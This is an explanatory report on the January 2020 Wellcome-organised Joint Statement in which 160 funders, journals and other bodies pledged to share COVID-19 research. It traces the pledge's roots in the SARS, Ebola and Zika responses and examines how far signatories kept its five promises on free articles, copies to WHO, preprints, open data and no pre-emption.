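# The January 2020 pledge by funders and journals to share COVID-19 research

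## How outbreak research is published, and the sharing promises made before 2020

On 31 January 2020 the Wellcome Trust, a London foundation that funds medical research, published a statement in which research funders, scientific journals and other bodies promised to share their findings on the new coronavirus quickly and openly. Eventually 160 organisations signed this Joint Statement. It updated a pledge that Wellcome had organised in February 2016, during the Zika epidemic, and that its signatories had written partly for future emergencies. Together, the two pledges offer an unusual chance to test whether organisations keep promises they made in an earlier crisis. Most of those promises address delays in the usual process by which scientific results reach readers.

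### From researcher to reader

Researchers submit a finished manuscript to one journal at a time. If the editor thinks it promising, peer reviewers (other specialists in the field, usually unpaid) check it for errors and advise the editor to accept it, reject it or ask for changes. Changes can take several rounds, and after a rejection the authors start again at another journal. *Is preprint the future of science?* (Xie, Shen and Wang, 2021) measured the time between authors first posting a draft online and a journal or conference publishing the finished paper. The gap averaged about seven months in biology and more than two years in economics.

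Even then, not everyone can read the paper, because many journals charge for a subscription or for each article. Publishers can lift this paywall in two ways that are easily confused. Anyone can open a free-to-read article on the publisher's site, but it carries no open licence and the publisher may restore the paywall later. An open access article stays free and usually has a licence that lets other people copy it, translate it or run software over its text. *Make Data Sharing Routine to Prepare for Public Health Emergencies* (Chretien, Rivers and Johansson, 2016) cites an estimate that about 71% of biomedical papers from 2011 to 2013 were free online by April 2014. Only about a quarter of those had been free from the day of publication.

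Authors can avoid both the wait and the paywall by posting a preprint, a draft that anyone can read before peer review. The physicist Paul Ginsparg started the first large online preprint server, arXiv, in 1991, and physicists and mathematicians adopted it early. A server for biology, bioRxiv, opened in 2013. Its medical counterpart, medRxiv, opened only in June 2019, after the Ebola and Zika epidemics had passed and six months before the coronavirus appeared.

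A paper reports conclusions and summary figures. Ideally, the underlying data are stored separately in a repository, a public archive that gives each dataset a permanent identifier. Geneticists have long used GenBank, which holds DNA and RNA sequences, but Chretien and colleagues point out that most other kinds of research data have no such accepted repository. Many journals therefore ask for a data availability statement, a note in the paper about where and how others can obtain the data. These statements can contain very little information. For example, *Improved dynamics of sharing research findings in the COVID-19 epidemic*, a study of how fast scientists share results in epidemics, offers its datasets "from the corresponding author on reasonable request", which lets the author decide what is reasonable.

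### Why researchers held results back

The 2003 epidemic of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) showed how poorly this system suits an emergency. Weijia Xing and colleagues traced a set of epidemiological studies of the outbreak and found that journals had published only 7% of them by the time the epidemic ended. In *Journals, Academics, and Pandemics*, the *PLoS Medicine* editors (2010) saw this figure as a criticism of journals, including their own. During the 2009 influenza pandemic, they had received a paper with worrying findings about seasonal flu vaccination and the pandemic strain. Another journal had already rejected it, and they took five months to publish it. They said they could not have reviewed such controversial data any faster.

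But journals account for only part of the SARS delay, since researchers had submitted no more than 22% of the studies while the epidemic lasted. They submitted the rest later partly because studies take time and partly because researchers are wary of losing credit.

Scientists earn jobs and grants largely by being first to publish, and releasing a dataset early risks letting someone else publish first. In a US survey that Chretien and colleagues cite, 28% of life scientists admitted delaying publication by more than six months to protect their priority or for other non-technical reasons. Of those who had shared data, information or materials, 25% said another scientist had then "scooped" them by publishing the result first. Early in the Zika epidemic, researchers in Brazil put virus genomes in a public database, and within two weeks another group had used them in a paper. The Brazilians felt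 that the paper gave them too little credit, but there was no agreed rule for judging whether they were right.

Journals gave researchers another reason to withhold results during an outbreak, since a paper could be rejected if its findings had already been released. In 1969 Franz Ingelfinger, editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that his journal would not publish findings that had already appeared elsewhere. Several other journals adopted this policy, known as the Ingelfinger rule. Its defenders valued it as a check on duplicate publication and on scientists who took unreviewed results to the press, while its critics thought it mainly protected the journals' income.

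There was a narrow exception for emergencies. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations for medical journals. In a few cases, such as a public health emergency, its *Notes for Authors* (1999) allowed authors to release results from a paper that a journal had accepted but not yet printed, but "only by arrangement with the editor". The present wording, in ICMJE's *Overlapping Publications*, does not require the editor's agreement. The committee now says that authors should release information with immediate implications for public health without worrying about later publication, and it encourages editors to give priority to those who do. Most of this change came after Ebola.

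### Ebola and the Geneva consultation

The Ebola epidemic that began in West Africa in late 2013 killed more than 11,000 people. In April 2014 an international group published the first three genomes of the virus, from patients in Guinea. Two months later a team at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts sequenced 99 more from Sierra Leone and immediately uploaded them to GenBank. Vaccine and drug developers contacted the team, and the sequences confirmed that the virus was spreading from person to person, without repeated infection from animals. Nobody released any new sequences for the next three months, although laboratories had certainly produced some and thousands of samples were in researchers' freezers. Three members of the Broad team, Yozwiak, Schaffner and Sabeti, described these events in *Nature* in 2015 and asked health agencies to call a meeting.

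Yozwiak and colleagues had a precedent in mind from the Human Genome Project. In 1996, in Bermuda, the heads of the project's main laboratories agreed to deposit longer stretches of sequence in GenBank within 24 hours of assembling them. In return, each laboratory kept the right to publish first on its own complete data. The agreement covered both speed and credit, among a small, stable group of people who expected to keep working together. Yozwiak and colleagues recognized that outbreaks lack this advantage, since each involves a new group of people, and suggested that other users of outbreak data respect the producers' stated publication plans for perhaps six months.

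The World Health Organization (WHO) held a meeting on data sharing in public health emergencies in Geneva on 1 and 2 September 2015, with scientists, funders, companies, journals and officials from more than 20 countries. *Developing Global Norms for Sharing Data and Results during Public Health Emergencies* (Modjarrad, Moorthy and colleagues, 2016), a report on the meeting by WHO staff, says that during the Ebola epidemic vaccine trial teams exchanged data faster than ever before and some sequencing groups published within days, but surveillance data came out slowly in the early part of the epidemic.

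Participants agreed that sharing before publication should become the norm in emergencies, and that anyone who declined to share should have to explain why. They wanted funders to rewrite their agreements to require grant holders to release quality-controlled interim results quickly. They also wanted the 12 months usually allowed between completing a clinical trial and disclosing its results to be "greatly shortened", but did not propose a new limit. Finally, they asked for a public log of all Ebola studies, so that someone could check which results had never been released.

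The journals' concession was the most definite result. *Can Data Sharing Become the Path of Least Resistance?* (*PLOS Medicine* editors, 2016) reports that the editors present represented the *BMJ*, the *Nature* journals, the PLOS journals and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where the Ingelfinger rule began. They declared that early disclosure in an emergency "should not and will not" prejudice publication. Modjarrad and colleagues call the belief that it would a misperception, though in 1999 that belief had been a fair reading of the rules. *Data sharing in public health emergencies* (Dye, Bartolomeos and colleagues, 2016) records that ICMJE then confirmed the new position for any emergency that WHO declares.

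Researchers still had other worries after the meeting. Those who produced data feared that others would analyse and publish them without acknowledgement, and some participants feared that companies would use the data to develop products too expensive for the populations that had supplied the data. Participants proposed template agreements to address these concerns, but the templates had not yet been written.

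### The Zika statement

In February 2016 WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern, its formal international alert, over a cluster of neurological disorders in Brazil that included microcephaly (babies born with abnormally small heads). Doctors suspected that the Zika virus was the cause. On Tuesday 9 February, Jeremy Farrar, then director of the Wellcome Trust, sent funders and journals a draft statement on sharing Zika data. He asked them to reply by 15:00 GMT the next day and proposed to publish by 22:00. Wellcome published the statement that Wednesday as *Global scientific community commits to sharing data on Zika*, with 33 signatories, including the US National Institutes of Health, the Chinese Centre for Disease Control and Prevention and the *Lancet*.

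The ideas in the draft were months old, since Farrar had talked to several colleagues before writing it and it drew openly on the Geneva consensus. Recruiting the signatories took about a day, and nobody negotiated the substance in that time. Both promises in the draft appear word for word in the final text. The other edits were slight. Someone polished the opening sentence, the signatories no longer describe themselves "as research funders and journals", and the closing appeal addresses "other organisations" instead of other journals and funders, presumably because medical charities and public health agencies had joined.

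The journals promised to make all their content on the Zika virus free to access. They also said that posting data or a preprint before submitting a paper "will not pre-empt its publication in these journals". Leading editors had already said this in Geneva, but more journals now signed on to it. The funders promised to require their researchers to set up ways of sharing interim and final data "as rapidly and widely as possible", including with WHO, once the data had been checked for quality.

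Of those promises, only the funders' clearly applied to future crises, because it covers "public health emergencies" in general. The free-access promise covers only Zika, so it would lapse with that epidemic, and a journal that put its coronavirus papers behind a paywall in 2020 would not have broken its 2016 promise. The no-pre-emption sentence doesn't mention a disease, but it is in the same clause as the Zika commitment, so a strict editor could have read it as applying only to Zika.

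Wellcome's *Statement on data sharing in public health emergencies* contained no deadline for sharing, no penalty, no reporting procedure and no provision for checking compliance. It also did not specify how long free access would last or whether it included a licence to reuse. Such omissions make it easier for an organisation to approve a text overnight. More organisations kept signing, and the statement eventually listed 57 signatories, including the drug company GlaxoSmithKline.

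The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières signed the pledge but soon criticised it publicly. Writing for the charity in *Knowledge sharing during public health emergencies*, Delaunay, Kahn and colleagues (2016) called the pledge a positive step but said it also showed the weakness of asking for data after an outbreak has begun. They wanted health authorities to set rules, before an outbreak or at its onset, for collecting standardised data and for storing and sharing patient samples. The Ebola response had produced clinical and laboratory data on more than 20,000 patients but no common system for using them. Katherine Littler, who had collected the signatures at Wellcome, came to a similar view, conceding a year later that the statement had exposed "the lack of a clear path to implementation". In *Progress in promoting data sharing in public health emergencies*, Littler, Boon and colleagues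 (2017) went on to list eight barriers, few of which a pledge alone could address, ranging from unequal research capacity between rich and poor countries to hopes of commercial profit.

WHO made a more concrete commitment through its own journal, the *Bulletin of the World Health Organization*. Under a scheme called Zika Open, the journal promised to post every Zika manuscript within 24 hours of receiving it, before peer review and under an open licence. If no suitable journal accepted the paper, WHO would still publish it as a citable working paper. Authors could therefore share a finding quickly and still have a dated claim to it.

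### How few papers appeared early

The no-pre-emption promise had removed a formal obstacle to preprints, so its effect should show in what researchers posted. Johansson, Reich and colleagues (2018), in *Preprints*, searched five preprint repositories for papers on Ebola (May 2014 to January 2016) and Zika (November 2015 to August 2017), then matched them to journal articles in PubMed, the main index of medical literature.

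| | Ebola | Zika |
|---|---|---|
| Preprints found | 75 | 174 |
| Journal articles | 1,641 | 2,187 |
| Preprints matched to a journal article | 45 | 84 |
| Share of journal articles with an earlier preprint | 2.7% | 3.8% |
| Matched preprints that contained original data | 7% | 46% |

In both epidemics, preprints appeared a median of roughly 150 days before the journal version, but hardly anyone posted them. Even Zika Open accounted for only two of the 174 Zika preprints. Perkins (2019), in *Letter to the editor*, looked at 16 papers that an earlier review had singled out as important in four epidemics, and found preprints for five of them, posted between 111 and 222 days before the journal version. These prominent papers were more likely than the average paper to have a preprint, but most still had none.

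The small rise from Ebola to Zika is weak evidence that the statement had an effect, since biologists were posting far more preprints on every subject by 2016. Among publishers that signed, 7.8% of articles had preprints, compared with 1.7% among those that did not, but the difference already existed before February 2016. Johansson and colleagues infer that journals friendly to preprints were more inclined to sign. Signatory publishers produced only about 29% of the Zika articles, and the statement gave no assurance to authors submitting to other journals.

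Johansson and colleagues say that few outbreak preprints were posted because most scientists either did not know they could post one or believed it would spoil their chances with a journal. They did not survey scientists, though funders later reported the same fear. Some medical editors also had doubts about preprints, and could keep the no-pre-emption promise without wanting authors to use it much. Peiperl (2018), in *Preprints in medical research*, noted that reviewers routinely make authors tone down overstated conclusions, that reporters may present a draft as a finding, and that some errors in medicine can injure people before anyone corrects them. PLOS, a signatory, was about to help authors in its basic biology journals post their submissions on bioRxiv, but held *PLOS Medicine* back from the arrangement for that reason.

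### Ebola again, and what the funders had put in place

In May 2018 Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of Congo, and Wellcome asked the signatories of the Zika statement to apply the same approach. Wellcome's *Sharing research findings and data relevant to the Ebola outbreak* repeats the Zika promises, with "the outbreak" in place of Zika, but goes further in two ways. It took effect although WHO had not declared an international emergency, and Wellcome wrote that it expected the principles to apply to similar outbreaks in future. This expectation made free access to articles part of an advance commitment for the first time.

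Wellcome lists 25 signatories to this statement, compared with 57 for the one on Zika. The *Lancet* and PLOS signed again, but Springer Nature, the *Science* journals, the *BMJ*, the JAMA Network, the *New England Journal of Medicine* and the US National Institutes of Health are missing from the list. Their absence does not show that they refused to share research, and most gave no public explanation. One funder told the health consultant Alice Norton in an interview that it had not signed because it could enforce rapid sharing on its researchers only in a declared international emergency, and there was none at the time.

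Norton was working for GloPID-R, a network of public and charitable funders of infectious disease research. Its working group on data had been trying since March 2016 to put the Zika statement into practice. The group published a consultation draft, *Principles for Data Sharing in Public Health Emergencies* (2017), and settled on seven principles: sharing should be timely, ethical, accessible, transparent, equitable, fair and of good quality. Timeliness came first, and funders were to treat fast release, "with as few access limitations as possible", as the norm and to work out before an emergency who would share what with whom.

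*Data Sharing in Public Health Emergencies to maximise health benefits* (Norton, 2019) reports how fifteen funders described their data-sharing rules. Twelve had some policy on sharing data. Six said they had a policy or grant condition on rapid sharing in emergencies, and four of the six could supply the wording. The European Commission had the strictest rule, which required researchers to share data within one month of generating them. It could also demand data from existing projects that turned out to be relevant to an emergency. The other policies did not define "rapid" as a specific length of time.

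Seven of the fifteen funders in Norton's survey had signed the Zika statement. Their answers give a rough test of the funders' promise to "require" sharing from their researchers, the only part of the statement that clearly reached beyond Zika. Three of the seven had written rules on rapid sharing. These were Wellcome, the UK Department for International Development and the Canadian Institutes of Health Research, and the Canadian institutes had also copied the statement's language into a call for Zika research. Norton records no such rule for the UK Medical Research Council, the Gates Foundation, the Institut Pasteur or the Japan Agency for Medical Research and Development, although the answers date from 2017 and 2018, after all four had made the promise. These four may have pressed their grant holders informally.

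Funders said the remaining obstacles included concerns about fairness between research groups, weak academic reward for publishing a dataset, uneven data quality and incompatible formats. They also cited the fear that early release would jeopardise a later paper, although the editors in Geneva had rejected penalising early release three years before. Norton was more concerned about when the rules took effect. Every rapid-sharing rule in the survey depended on a "public health emergency", and none defined the term well. If funders wait for WHO to declare one, the rule does not apply in the early weeks of an outbreak, when good data might still prevent the emergency. Norton suggested applying the duty to share to research on pathogens with epidemic potential, whether or not anyone had declared an emergency.

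GloPID-R's *Roadmap for Data Sharing in Public Health Emergencies* (2019) took up that advice six months before the first coronavirus cases. The network had also commissioned six case studies of past outbreaks, in which researchers and health agencies had seldom shared data, or had shared them too late to help. GloPID-R's *Data sharing during West Africa Ebola public health emergency* (2019) lists the failure to provide timely data among the main obstacles to the response there. Data moved fastest between people who had worked together before the outbreak and trusted one another. When official channels stalled, they used private contacts.

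## The statement of 31 January 2020: what was promised, who signed and who checked

On 30 January 2020 WHO declared an international public health emergency over the new coronavirus. Yasinski's *Journals Open Access to Coronavirus Resources* reports that there were 9,826 confirmed cases and 213 deaths by then. Wellcome published the Joint Statement on 31 January. The signatories called on researchers, journals and funders to share findings and data, reaffirmed the principles of the Zika statement, and made five promises, which Wellcome's *Sharing research data and findings relevant to the novel coronavirus (COVID-19) outbreak* lists.

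### The five promises

The list makes journals responsible for sending the copies to WHO and researchers responsible for sharing the data. It doesn't assign the other three promises to anyone, so the parties shown for them in the middle column below are inferred from who controls each step.

| Promise | Who had to act | What would count as keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Free articles | Journals and publishers | Anyone can read each peer-reviewed paper on the outbreak as soon as it appears, at least until the outbreak ends |
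| Copies to WHO | Journals | The journal sends WHO each relevant manuscript on submission, and the author knows |
| Early papers | Researchers, whom journals and funders could oblige | A preprint is public before the journal version and states whether the data are available |
| Open data | Researchers, whom funders could oblige | Interim and final data, with protocols, reach other researchers, health agencies and WHO as fast as possible |
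| No-pre-emption | Journals | Early release of data or a preprint does not count against a paper, and authors know this |

The first promise was easy to meet. A publisher could use open access or make papers free to read "at least for the duration of the outbreak", and nobody defined when an outbreak ends. The promise also covered less than the equivalent one on Zika in 2016, when journals offered all their content on the virus. On a plain reading, that included editorials and news, whereas the Joint Statement covers only peer-reviewed research. In a parallel undertaking, 42 journals and publishers, marked with asterisks on Wellcome's list, also agreed to place their coronavirus papers, with any available data, in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles, on terms that make reuse easier.

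The Zika statement did not include a promise to send copies to WHO, but medical editors knew the idea. Moorthy, Henao Restrepo and colleagues (2020), in *Data sharing for novel coronavirus (COVID-19)*, point out that ICMJE already wanted information critical to public health to go to WHO before publication. The promise to send copies is the most exact of the five because it specifies who sends them and when. Journals had to tell authors about the transfer but did not need their consent. The 2020 statement did not specify what WHO would do with the manuscripts. WHO is not on the list of signatories, although its journal, the *Bulletin*, is.

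The preprint promise went furthest beyond what was agreed in 2016, when journals had undertaken only to tolerate preprints. In 2020 the signatories promised to help make sure that researchers posted them. But authors decide whether to post a preprint, and the signatories were all organisations. Most coronavirus papers had no preprint, and when the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) looked into why, it found that no group of signatories felt able to take full responsibility for the promise, for example by making preprints compulsory.

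The new text's commitment on data is weaker in one respect than that of the 2016 Zika statement. In 2016, funders promised to "require" their researchers to set up ways of sharing data. The new text omits that word, along with the condition that someone check the quality of the data first. The signatories added the protocols and standards that researchers used to collect the data, without which outsiders can easily misread a dataset. Both statements use the phrase "as rapidly and widely as possible", and it is still hard to say when a researcher has fallen short of it.

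The no-pre-emption promise partly became a duty to inform, as the signatories undertook to help ensure that "authors are clear" about the rule. This was a sensible change, because Johansson and colleagues had blamed the scarcity of Zika preprints partly on authors who did not know the rule or did not trust it. The sentence also shows how closely Wellcome worked from the Zika statement. It refers to publication "in these journals", although the list has not mentioned any particular journals. The phrase made sense in the Zika statement because it came directly after a promise by "journal signatories".

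### "Work together to help ensure"

In all five promises, the signatories only "commit to work together to help ensure" the result. The Zika statement said more directly that journals "will make" their content free and funders "will require" sharing. An organisation that promises to help ensure a result has not committed itself to achieving it, and as one of 160 signatories it can always blame the others for a failure. On a strict reading, a journal could have charged for its coronavirus papers and still argued that it had helped in some other way.

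The wording is defensible, because hardly any signatory could have guaranteed all five results by itself. A funder cannot remove a publisher's paywall, for example, and a journal cannot release a laboratory's data. The alternative was to write separate duties for each type of organisation, as Wellcome had done for journals and funders in 2016. Because universities, drug companies and preprint servers were also signing, that would have made the statement longer and probably delayed it.

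Chiarelli, Loffreda and colleagues (2022) evaluated the Joint Statement for Wellcome and two other funders in *From intent to impact*. They take the phrase as a sign that the signatories wanted to encourage openness and did not have formal monitoring in mind. At least one large signatory nevertheless treated the promises as its own. For *Scholarly Communication in Times of Crisis*, a report on how academic publishing coped with the pandemic, Waltman, Pinfield and colleagues (2021) asked five publishers how they had carried out the statement. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature* and more than 3,000 other journals, answered that by signing, it had "committed to the following actions", which it listed.

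The clause contains one promise that an outsider could check, to work together, and the record on it is poor. Chiarelli and colleagues found no formal arrangement for signatories to exchange good practice or learn from one another's mistakes. Each organisation devised its own procedures. RoRI reached a similar conclusion about preprints, where success depended on joint action by publishers, funders and researchers, and "this didn't happen". The main exception, discussed below, was a group of publishers that tried to speed up peer review.

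### How much the signatories had agreed in advance

Wellcome's staff wrote the statement by updating the Zika text and the 2018 Ebola version, then sent it to the organisations that had signed in 2016. According to Chiarelli and colleagues, most replied favourably and a few suggested wording changes. Only one organisation that Wellcome approached declined to sign, and the evaluation does not name it. More than 50 had agreed by the time the statement appeared, according to Research Professional News' *Research organisations commit to data-sharing drive, as respiratory virus continues to spread*.

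Only a small part of the statement repeated existing commitments, which were the funders' general promise of 2016 and the looser expectation of 2018 about similar outbreaks. The rest was new, including the promises to send manuscripts to WHO and to see that researchers posted preprints. Wellcome asked each organisation to sign again, and any of them could have refused.

Wellcome already had a tested text, a list of people to send it to and a reputation for having done this before, which probably explains how it could publish so soon after WHO's declaration. The people Chiarelli and colleagues interviewed thought the early date mattered a great deal, because organisations would otherwise have joined another initiative or made their own arrangements. The preparation saved time and could do so again in a later crisis, but it did not bind anyone.

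The statement does not refer to the declaration of 30 January, so the declaration was not formally a trigger, but the timing suggests that it mattered. By then, scientists in China had already released the first genome of the virus. Elsevier, the largest academic publisher, and Springer Nature both launched coronavirus pages during January. Norton had warned that rules which wait for an emergency miss the first weeks of an outbreak, and the Joint Statement missed them too.

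The signatories "intend to apply the principles of this statement" to similar future outbreaks where sharing would bring a significant public health benefit. This advance commitment is broader than the 2016 text because it covers all five promises. It is also vaguer, since "intend" is weaker than "will" and nobody is responsible for deciding when the benefit is significant enough.

Organisations that joined later accepted the same terms as the first group. *Springer Nature response to novel coronavirus, 2019-nCoV* (2020) contains a copy of the statement from the day of the launch, and its five promises match Wellcome's current version word for word. Wellcome has made only minor edits to the rest of the text, such as replacing the provisional name of the disease.

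### Who signed, and why

Nearly 100 organisations had signed by mid-February, and the list eventually reached 160. Chiarelli and colleagues count 40 publishers and journals, 29 research funders, 14 learned societies and society publishers, 13 research organisations and five preprint servers. The rest include universities, health agencies, charities and drug companies such as Johnson & Johnson and Takeda. The five biggest academic publishers (Elsevier, Sage, Springer Nature, Taylor & Francis and Wiley) signed, as did the Chinese and US disease control agencies.

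Springer Nature, the US National Institutes of Health and the other prominent organisations that had not signed the 2018 Ebola statement all signed this one. One funder had told Norton that it stayed out in 2018 because no emergency had been declared, which could explain their return. The threat this outbreak posed to their own countries would explain it equally well.

The signatories covered much more of the relevant research than those of the Zika statement had. The publishers that signed the Zika statement accounted for only about 29% of Zika articles. Chiarelli and colleagues could establish whether a signatory was involved, as publisher, funder or employer of an author, for roughly 60,000 coronavirus papers and preprints. A signatory was involved in just under 85% of these. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later one also counts funders and employers, and it leaves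 out most coronavirus papers, for which the records were too incomplete to tell.

Few universities and research institutes signed, even though they employ the people who write the papers and hold the data, and influence their work daily. Chiarelli and colleagues suggest that many did not sign because the opening appeal mentions only "researchers, journals and funders". Of those that did sign, one changed its press office's rules so that staff could publicise preprints, and another required all its new coronavirus projects to share data and results as early as possible. But most institutions had made no promise, which left mainly funders and journals to keep the promises on preprints and data.

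To learn why organisations signed, Chiarelli and colleagues surveyed all 160 and received 55 replies. Respondents could tick several reasons:

- 87% said the statement was in line with what they were already doing about COVID-19.
- 57% said it helped them show that they were aligned with similar organisations.
- 45% found it a useful focus for discussions about open research.

One interviewee described the exercise as "preaching to the choir". A publisher told the evaluators that it had already complied when Wellcome's call came. Many survey respondents had begun their pandemic response before they signed. The survey's weakness is that two-thirds of signatories did not answer, and those that had done little after signing may have been the least inclined to reply. Of those that did answer, 11% had not told anyone, inside or outside the organisation, that they had signed.

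Organisations had little reason not to sign. Signing brought favourable publicity, committed them mostly to things they approved of and exposed them to no inspection. Chiarelli and colleagues do not see the publicity as a drawback, because it helped to attract well-known names. They also argue that a statement can influence what an organisation does without changing what it believes, for instance by turning a general wish to help into particular steps. That is plausible, but a list of organisations that signed willingly is poor evidence that the pledge could have influenced a reluctant one.

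### Finding the coronavirus papers

Someone had to identify a paper as coronavirus research before a journal could make it free to read or forward it to WHO, and this took real work. The disease did not yet have its present name on 31 January. When Waltman and colleagues later assembled the literature, they had to search titles and abstracts for seven terms, from "2019-ncov" to "sars-2". The statement also does not say how broadly "relevant to the outbreak" applies. Coronavirus research soon included a substantial amount of social science, whereas the drafters of the Zika text had virology in mind.

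Publishers of all sizes therefore set up new procedures. Chiarelli and colleagues report that publishers added tags or keywords to their manuscript-tracking software. Some then used these labels to fill public web pages with their coronavirus papers. Elsevier, Wiley, the *BMJ* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* ran such pages, and the preprint servers medRxiv and bioRxiv created a joint collection.

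Springer Nature systematically searched its subscription journals for coronavirus papers so that it could remove their paywalls. It limited this policy to primary research articles. Hindawi, an open access publisher with more than 200 journals, had no paywalls to remove, but its staff labelled coronavirus submissions on arrival to save time. They quickly rejected types of article that its journals did not publish, such as letters, so that authors could submit them elsewhere. Editors handling the remaining submissions received template letters asking reviewers to prioritise those papers.

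Funders had less to set up, since most of those in the survey cited policies they already had, though some rewrote the terms of their coronavirus grants. Ireland's Health Research Board, for example, required applicants to its emergency programme to submit a data management plan and strongly encouraged them to publish their study protocols. Such terms normally applied only to new coronavirus grants, so a researcher who began studying the virus with money from an older grant would not have agreed to them.

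### Copies for WHO

Four of the five publishers in the account by Waltman and colleagues describe sending manuscripts to WHO. The fifth, the Royal Society, does not mention doing so.

*eLife*, a non-profit journal, added a notice to the email that authors received after submitting, and at first its staff forwarded the coronavirus papers by hand. PLOS sent WHO all its coronavirus articles and used its notice to encourage authors to post a preprint as well. Hindawi also told authors that it would share their papers, and did so until WHO asked it to stop because WHO was "inundated with articles".

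Springer Nature had the most formal procedure. It notified authors and gave them 24 hours to raise concerns, although the statement required only that they know their papers were being shared. The promise covered every relevant manuscript from the moment of submission, but Springer Nature sent only papers that its journals had peer reviewed, which left out those that editors rejected without review. The company and WHO ended the arrangement by mutual agreement on 26 November 2020, less than ten months after the statement, when the pandemic was far from over.

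WHO had difficulty because there were so many papers. Waltman and colleagues estimate that about 150,000 peer-reviewed coronavirus papers and similar works appeared between January 2020 and April 2021, or more than 9,000 a month. Journals received many more than they published, and a paper that one signatory rejected was due to go to WHO again when its authors submitted it to another signatory. Health agencies were short of people who could read and sort the material. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention assigned staff to this and published a weekly digest, which typically summarised between 11 and 19 articles.

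The promise also overlapped with the one on preprints. If authors had posted every paper before peer review, WHO could have read them all online without needing private copies. Moorthy and colleagues announced that WHO's own journal, the *Bulletin*, would offer a public route of this kind by reviving its Zika Open scheme as COVID-19 Open. Urgent findings could also reach WHO without a journal. An interviewee at a public health agency told Chiarelli and colleagues that, when the Omicron variant appeared, South Africa discussed its findings in detail with WHO well before any publication.

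Chiarelli and colleagues count the copies sent to WHO among the statement's successes, but they don't report how many manuscripts arrived or were used. The publishers' own accounts support only the narrower judgement that several large signatories more or less kept this promise for some months, and that at least two of them then stopped at WHO's request or with its agreement. The publishers that stopped can hardly be blamed for doing so. The fault lies in the promise, which specified who should send the papers and when but made no provision for sorting them.

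### The Rapid Review Initiative

None of the five promises concerned the speed of peer review, but some signatories took up this problem. Hurst and Greaves (2021) recall in *COVID-19 Rapid Review cross-publisher initiative* that Hindawi, PLOS and the Royal Society began by passing submissions that did not suit their own journals to more suitable ones. The three publishers, together with *eLife*, F1000 Research and PeerJ, then launched the COVID-19 Rapid Review Initiative with an open letter on 27 April 2020, which PLOS (2020) reproduced. A data policy registry and a preprint review service also signed the letter. The group eventually had 22 members.

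It introduced two ways to save time. Volunteer reviewers in a shared pool agreed to report within five working days, and a rejected paper could move to another publisher with its reviews, so that the next journal did not have to start again. Members also agreed to help authors post preprints and to insist on data availability statements, which made two of the Joint Statement's promises more practical.

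About 1,500 volunteer reviewers signed up within a few days, and the total later passed 2,000, but editors made little use of them. Greaves, Treadway and Caswell report in *Speeding up peer review and manuscript publication during COVID19* that when the pool stood at 1,800, publishers had invited only 10% to review anything, and 2% of those had submitted a report. Taken literally, these percentages amount to about four reports. Hurst and Greaves suggest that editors may have known too little about the volunteers' expertise or been reluctant to rely on strangers.

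At the time of the same count, no manuscript had been transferred between publishers in the group, either before or after review. In a small survey, many authors said they had preferred to submit afresh to another journal. Hurst and Greaves concluded that the group needed to persuade authors that passing on sometimes negative reports was "not a bad thing". At the end of the year the organisers admitted that both ideas had failed. Greaves and Hurst (2021), in *COVID-19 Rapid Reviewers Collaboration*, were prouder of the consensus they had built on open research, including a joint rule on depositing data that they were about to announce for the group's original journals.

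Journals nevertheless became much faster. Every publisher in the group handled coronavirus papers faster than other papers, and the same happened well beyond the group. Kousha and Thelwall (2022), in *Covid-19 refereeing duration and impact in major medical journals*, examined 97 leading medical journals as well as *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. On average, coronavirus papers submitted in 2020 went through review 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast as papers on other subjects submitted between 2017 and 2020.

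Hurst and Greaves credit the reviewer pool with part of their group's speed, but their own figures make this hard to believe. More likely, editors gave coronavirus papers priority, rejected more of them without review and found their usual reviewers willing to hurry. Chiarelli and colleagues doubt that reviewers could keep up such a pace after the emergency. The Initiative still matters because it is the clearest example of signatories working together, as the Joint Statement literally said they would. They found it easier to agree on common rules than to get editors and authors to change their habits.

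### Who checked

Wellcome did not ask signatories to report on their actions and published no measures of success with the statement, so any checking in the early years was up to the signatories. Chiarelli and colleagues asked 15 publishers and 12 funders about their monitoring. It was more common among the publishers, some of which tracked how many of their coronavirus papers had a preprint or a linked dataset, but it was uneven. Springer Nature told Waltman and colleagues that all its journals publishing coronavirus research had informed authors of the requirements, but that checking compliance "was more challenging and varied" between journals because the publisher had put its effort into reviewing and publishing papers quickly.

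Most of the funders did not monitor their success in carrying out the pledge. One said that it did "not have the instruments to do this" and that data sharing was even harder to track, although it had looked at how open the preprints and data from its own coronavirus funding call were. Funders learn what their researchers publish mainly from grant reports and surveys, which arrive late and rely on self-reporting.

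Some funders also reasoned that if the publishers kept their promises, the funders' researchers would be keeping them too. For free access, this is true only when the researcher publishes with a signatory. It isn't true for data, because journals see at most the data behind finished papers, while the statement also covers interim results that may never reach a journal. The funders were better placed to enforce the promise than the publishers they relied on, because they could make sharing a condition of their grants.

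Chiarelli and colleagues found no publisher or funder that had any measures against people who ignored the promises. The statement set no penalties for researchers who withheld their data or posted no preprint, or for signatories that broke their promises. Wellcome had no procedure for removing an organisation from the list of signatories.

Two outside evaluations examined the pledge, but neither was fully independent. Waltman and colleagues, who published theirs in 2021, included staff of five signatory publishers. Wellcome, UK Research and Innovation and the Gates Foundation, all signatories, commissioned the 2022 evaluation. Both teams nonetheless concluded that signatories had broadly delivered free access but had fallen well short on preprints and data, so there is little sign that they were lenient. The larger limitation is that the 2022 evaluators judged signatories only as groups.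 They say they did not set out to assess any individual organisation's compliance, so a signatory that did nothing has never had to explain why.

Because nobody had chosen measures at the start, the evaluators also had to devise them two years later from incomplete records. They recommend that a future statement come with indicators for each type of organisation, at once or within a few weeks, and guidance on carrying out each promise. They expect definite targets to put some organisations off, but think better compliance would be worth having fewer signatures. The Joint Statement provides no test of this view, because Wellcome chose not to set such targets and collected 160 signatures.

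## Making articles free to read

Of the five promises, free access depended least on cooperation between organisations. A publisher that controls the rights to an article can make it free without waiting for the author, the funder or anyone else. Outsiders can also check whether it has done so, because databases record which papers are free to read. Publishers mostly kept this promise, though for a large share of the papers they had promised only temporary access.

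### Opening one subject

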